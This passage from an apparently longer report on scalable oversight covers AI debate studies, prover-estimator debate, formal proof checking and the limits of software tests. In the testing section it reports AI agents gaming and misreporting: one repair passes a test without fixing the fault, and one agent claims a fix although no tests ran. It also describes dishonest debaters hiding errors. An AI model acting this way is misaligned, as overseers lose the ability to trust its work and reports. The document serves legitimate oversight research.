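Combining all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate gives a more reliable estimate. Their accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the final figure. Debate evidently helped, but these judges were still wrong about 40% of the time. Their final accuracy was about 10 points higher than after consultancy, but the margin of error on that difference was about 12 points, so the advantage is less certain.

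Weighting votes by confidence produced the highest accuracy, but the gain over a simple vote was small. The weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 groups and the simple vote in 45. With about three people per group, this is close to the 66% expected from a majority vote of independent judges who are each right 61% of the time. Discussion among people did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

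Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they gave only 28% of the verdicts. An organization could send the remaining cases to a specialist.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them. They also acknowledge that the questions required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. A participant who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can probably answer the question about policy. Judging a debate about whether a step in a physics derivation is valid may be much harder.

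### Contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 skeptics. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, citing sources it had been given. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

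| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Skeptics also improved after consultancy, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for them. The skeptics' first answers were nearly as accurate as the other group's, so their general views did little to reduce their accuracy on these claims.

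Consultancy did badly mainly because wrong advisers were persuasive. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, and the judge switched in about half of them. Based on the published counts, judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right, but only 37% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would be right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. Advice and debate would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. An organization choosing between debate and advice from a strong model should therefore compare debate with an adviser that chooses its own answer, as in the open consultancy trials, because that is the advice it would get.

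### When AI systems are the judges

Debates take people a long time to judge (about 11 minutes each in the COVID-19 study), so developers may want weaker AI models to judge them instead. When Carro and colleagues tested AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models started out much more accurate than people, probably because they already knew the relevant facts, so they had less room to improve.

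*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines whether a weaker model's verdicts could serve as a training reward, the score that determines which answers a model learns to repeat. One AI system proposed and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution. For comparison, other judges heard only from the system that had proposed the solution.

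Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models tested, mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions, and had no detectable effect in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one combination where it didn't help, the judge started summarizing what the critic said instead of testing it. Among the correct verdicts reviewed for that combination, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one.

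Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing where debate helped. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so a single critique would have worked just as well with less effort. The study tested only five combinations, so the conditions for success are a plausible hypothesis. It measured the verdicts' accuracy but did not train any model on them.

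Weak judges might do better if the AI models advising them tried to agree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* on 620 expert-level questions to which two strong AI models had given different answers, one of them right. In their method, the models look for the *crux*, the premise or step that explains why they disagree, and either model can change its answer, which was not allowed in the debates used for comparison.

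With two weak models as judges, accuracy averaged 62.1% after this process, 57.0% when the advisers made their cases separately, and 49.2% after debate. The debate figure is about what the judges would have scored by picking one of the two proposed answers at random.

But the judges contributed very little to the 62.1%. The advisers settled on the same answer in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted that answer in 605 of 607 cases. The result mostly measures how often two strong models persuade each other of the truth. On average, the more accurate adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time on its own.

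When two experts disagree, a judge has a reason to investigate, but when both give the same wrong answer, the question appears settled. Jiang and colleagues call this an "agreement trap" and assume that the advisers are generally trying to find the truth. A stronger judge did slightly better with debate.

### Cases too long for anyone to refute

In the hidden-story debates, an honest debater could often win by finding the right quotation. But sometimes an honest debater knows that the other side's case is wrong and can't say where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported tests with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

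Suppose a debater claims that a program is secure and divides that claim into 500 smaller ones about the program's parts, each of which would take a week to check. The opponent has good reason to think that one of them is false, but doesn't know which. If the opponent challenges one at random, they have a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the false one. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound claim, finds nothing wrong, and may conclude that the program is secure. This can happen even if the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is.

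The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest case for the program's security might also require 500 claims. Errors would be easier to find if debaters wrote out every part of their case in enough detail for a person to check, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that nobody has to write out the whole case.

Their alternative, *prover-estimator debate*, changes what the opponent has to do:

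1. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and divides the case for it into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

The estimator no longer has to find the error. If a case consists of 100 independent claims that must all be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 97%, the whole case has only about a 5% chance of being right (0.97¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover has to pick a claim and show that 97% is unreasonable, which it can't reliably do if it doesn't know which claims are true.

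Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using comparable computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a *stable* way to divide its case, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion's probability. The case with 100 claims is unstable, because lowering the probability of each claim from 100% to 97% takes the conclusion from certain to very unlikely. A case with three independent pieces of evidence, any one of which would be enough, is much more stable, because lowering each from 95% to 92% still leaves the conclusion more than 99.9% likely.

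The method therefore errs on the side of caution, rejecting some sound work that no stable argument supports. For a large code change, the prover might have to supply many overlapping tests instead of one long chain of reasoning.

The proof also assumes that the prover can divide the problem into smaller ones and that people answer the final small questions correctly. In practice, judges sometimes overlook a clear argument, as they did in the Michael experiment. Developers would also have to train both systems until neither could do much better by changing its strategy. Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The paper includes no trial with human judges.

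The stability requirement is hardest to meet for work that depends entirely on a long chain of exact steps, such as a mathematical proof. One false step can ruin a proof, however plausible the rest is, so a reviewer must be nearly certain of each one.

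## Tests and formal proofs in place of human reading

A computer can check every step of a proof with near certainty if someone writes the proof in a precise enough language. Software tests also replace some reading by running the code and comparing its results with the expected ones. In both cases, a person no longer has to follow everything but still has to judge whether the computer checked the right thing.

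### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with large computer calculations. Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that twelve referees worked on the proof for years until they were exhausted and quit. Cambridge University Press reports that they had checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to check everything. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification from the referees.

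Hales had meanwhile started a project to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check it. An international team finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but one set of calculations took about 5,000 processor-hours.

In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the team reports correcting hundreds of small errors. The most significant error was in the most technically difficult part of the original text. The team also found that a bug in one of the original programs had caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two cases. The computer checked a heavily revised proof, so this check doesn't show that the 1998 version was free of errors.

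### What a proof checker verifies

The team mainly used the program HOL Light. Its core has only a few hundred lines of code and builds every proof from ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Lean, which was used for the AI-written proofs described below, also checks each proof against fixed rules and a short list of permitted axioms.

The checker applies the same rules to a proof about balls as to one about prime numbers, so it needs no knowledge of the field. A longer proof takes more computer time, but the program still checks every step the same way. Length and specialization therefore don't affect how reliably it checks the steps. The checker could have a bug, so the Kepler team also ran the main part of the proof through a second program.

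Someone still has to read the statement that the computer proved. For the Kepler conjecture, it says that for every packing there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1:

number of balls with centers less than r from the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

Each ball has radius 1 and volume 4π/3, and a spherical container of radius r has volume 4πr³/3. Dividing the number of balls by r³ gives the share of the container they fill, apart from balls that stick out at the edge. The same division turns the right side into π/√18 + c/r. As the container grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, or about 74%.

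A small change in wording could make this theorem useless. Suppose someone had written "for every r there is a number c" instead of choosing c first. Any container holds a finite number of balls, so a large enough c would always exist, and the statement would be true without limiting the density. The checker would accept a proof of it, and a reader would need some mathematical training to notice the mistake, even though the statement fits on one line.

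The definitions need the same care, because if "packing" allowed balls to overlap, the theorem would be about something else. Hales and colleagues therefore proved simple facts about their definitions, for example that the formal version of π matches a well-known series. They say that auditors should also rerun the proof, look for unapproved axioms, and allow for the possibility that someone cheated. Only a small part of this work requires specialized mathematical knowledge.

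"A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture" gives a single statement, translated by hand from one proof checker to another, as the most likely place for an error. Part of the proof was checked in Isabelle, and HOL Light accepted the translated result as an assumption. If the translation was wrong, the combined proof could fail even though each program had checked its own part correctly.

### How people checked AI-written proofs in 2026

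AI agents now do some of the translation that took the Kepler team so long. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Dong, October 2026) describes using them to translate the proof of that conjecture into Lean. Mathematicians prepared an outline and explicit milestone statements, which helped them see where the agents were stuck.

The same month, OpenAI released papers by an internal AI model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which can greatly reduce how much a person has to read. One paper about the zeta function has 199 pages, but its formal statement has nine lines and uses a definition from Lean's shared library. For a set of ten OpenAI results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

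However, Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The release that noze describes listed its results as "agent-reviewed", but an AI reviewer may misread a problem in the same way as the AI system that translated it, and a proof checker can't detect this. G-Research's *Lean 4 Datasets* points to a list of errors in formal statements in ProofNet, a collection of mathematical problems. On a public leaderboard for Lean, the organizers review each new problem before accepting it, and software verifies the solutions.

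Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) by the usual method takes about n³ operations. In November, OpenAI's model proved in a 111-page paper that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the accompanying statement file as short and readable. The file specifies which operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, and gives the exponent as 9/4. A tool called Comparator can check that a Lean proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's standard axioms. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt the proof and that two separate checkers accepted it.

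The formal statement proved in Lean differs slightly from the paper's main theorem, which also allows division and gives a minimum number of multiplications and divisions for every n. Maier explains that leaving out division matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite number systems can avoid division without changing the exponent. A reader who didn't know Strassen's result would have trouble judging whether the omission was serious.

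People also had reasons to read beyond the formal statement, since a checker can confirm a theorem without helping anyone see why it is true or which parts are important. Several mathematicians found their own proofs that the exponent is at most 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an account of that half of the result. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians noticed that the November paper also contained a major result about the size of circuits, which OpenAI had overlooked.

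The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the ordinary sphere. A single counterexample is enough to disprove it, and OpenAI's model found one in December. The work fills six papers totaling about 465 pages, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*.

The Lean proof covers much less than the papers. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that it establishes one counterexample, while the papers also argue that there are infinitely many. It also takes a different route from the lead paper, so someone who heard only that the result had a Lean proof might wrongly assume that Lean had checked that paper's argument. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, welcomed the Lean proof but noted that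 the other argument, which uses a method Morrison helped develop, didn't have one yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!"

A Lean file also proves nothing until someone runs the checker. OpenAI said it had not run the checker when it added these files to its public collection, but GeekRadar cites a public report that Lean accepted the proof with no steps left out. The first question in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) is whether the formal statement matches the standard conjecture without hidden assumptions.

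### Why passing tests is weaker evidence

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, but a test covers only the inputs someone chose. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Programmers test software on inputs that seem likely to reveal mistakes. This works well for flaws that affect many inputs, but not for rare ones. If a flaw affects one input in 10,000, a hundred random tests will miss it about 99% of the time. An attacker, however, may search for the exact input that fails.

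In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,030 runs in which AI agents wrote or repaired Python code. They ran the available tests, then used software to look for signs of security flaws. They examined the flagged programs by hand and confirmed 170 that had passed the tests but were still vulnerable. Judging from the published percentages, the agent had left out a necessary protection in 82 cases, introduced a new vulnerability in 52, and added an inadequate defense in 36.

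In one task, a program built an operating system command from text that an outsider could supply, so an attacker could insert their own command. The agent limited the length of the text and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests supplied only harmless text, so the program passed. A security specialist could have written a test with a malicious command, but writing one requires the same knowledge as finding the flaw by reading the code.

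The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the runs. The share of test-passing programs that were vulnerable may differ, because the total may include runs that failed the tests, and the scan may have missed some flaws. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, on tasks chosen for their security risks. The study is better evidence about what tests can miss than about how often current agents write vulnerable code.

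Even a test aimed at the right problem can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examined 118 attempts by two small AI models to repair 31 software problems. One problem was in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, where a "flush" command had no effect. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and this command is meant to send it on immediately.

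One model made the program flush automatically after every piece of text but left the flush command itself broken. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point, so the program passed the test because of the automatic flushes. The repair also passed every other official check that Gao used.

Gao then cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command, and the repair failed. The repair also caused a crash with some outputs that had worked before. The other model repaired the command properly, but both repairs had the same results on the official test, so nobody could have told them apart from those results alone.

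In another case, an agent's edit broke a function that the testing software needed to start. Neither of the requested sets of tests ran, but the agent claimed to have fixed the problem. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the tests ran and whether they tried the operation that matters. Gao's examples don't show how often such failures happen. People can also overlook the limits of tests even after a warning, as the programmers in the silent-defect experiment did.

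Programmers can prove that software works instead of testing it. Hales and colleagues mention two large examples, a compiler (which translates code into instructions for a computer) and the core of an operating system. But such a proof covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. If no written requirement forbids outsiders from running commands, a program could meet every requirement and still let them do so.

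### Work without a specification

Proofs and tests both need a *specification*, a precise description of what the work has to achieve. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) writes that verification leaves open the question "did I write down the right thing?" Mathematicians can usually agree on an answer, because a well-known conjecture already has a precise meaning.

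Most reports and plans have no specification that software can check them against. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city build a tram line. Software can check that the costs add up and that each quotation appears in its source. It can't determine whether the passenger forecast is sensible, or whether faster journeys justify demolishing thirty homes. The city could tell the system to choose the option with the lowest cost per passenger, and software could check that it had done so. But people who care about the homes would then object to the rule instead.

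Rules that cover only part of what matters can be easy to satisfy without achieving their purpose. For example, a report can cite a source for every claim even if half of the sources don't support the claims they're cited for. Software can check that a source exists, but finding out whether it supports a claim usually requires reading it.

Mechanical checks can still leave people more time for the parts that need judgment. In the earlier model of limited time, a reviewer with one hour for 60 parts caught 18% of the errors. If software could fully check 50 of those parts, the reviewer would have six minutes for each of the other ten and would catch 70% of the errors in them. The 70% figure is probably optimistic, because the parts software can't check are likely to be the hardest to review.
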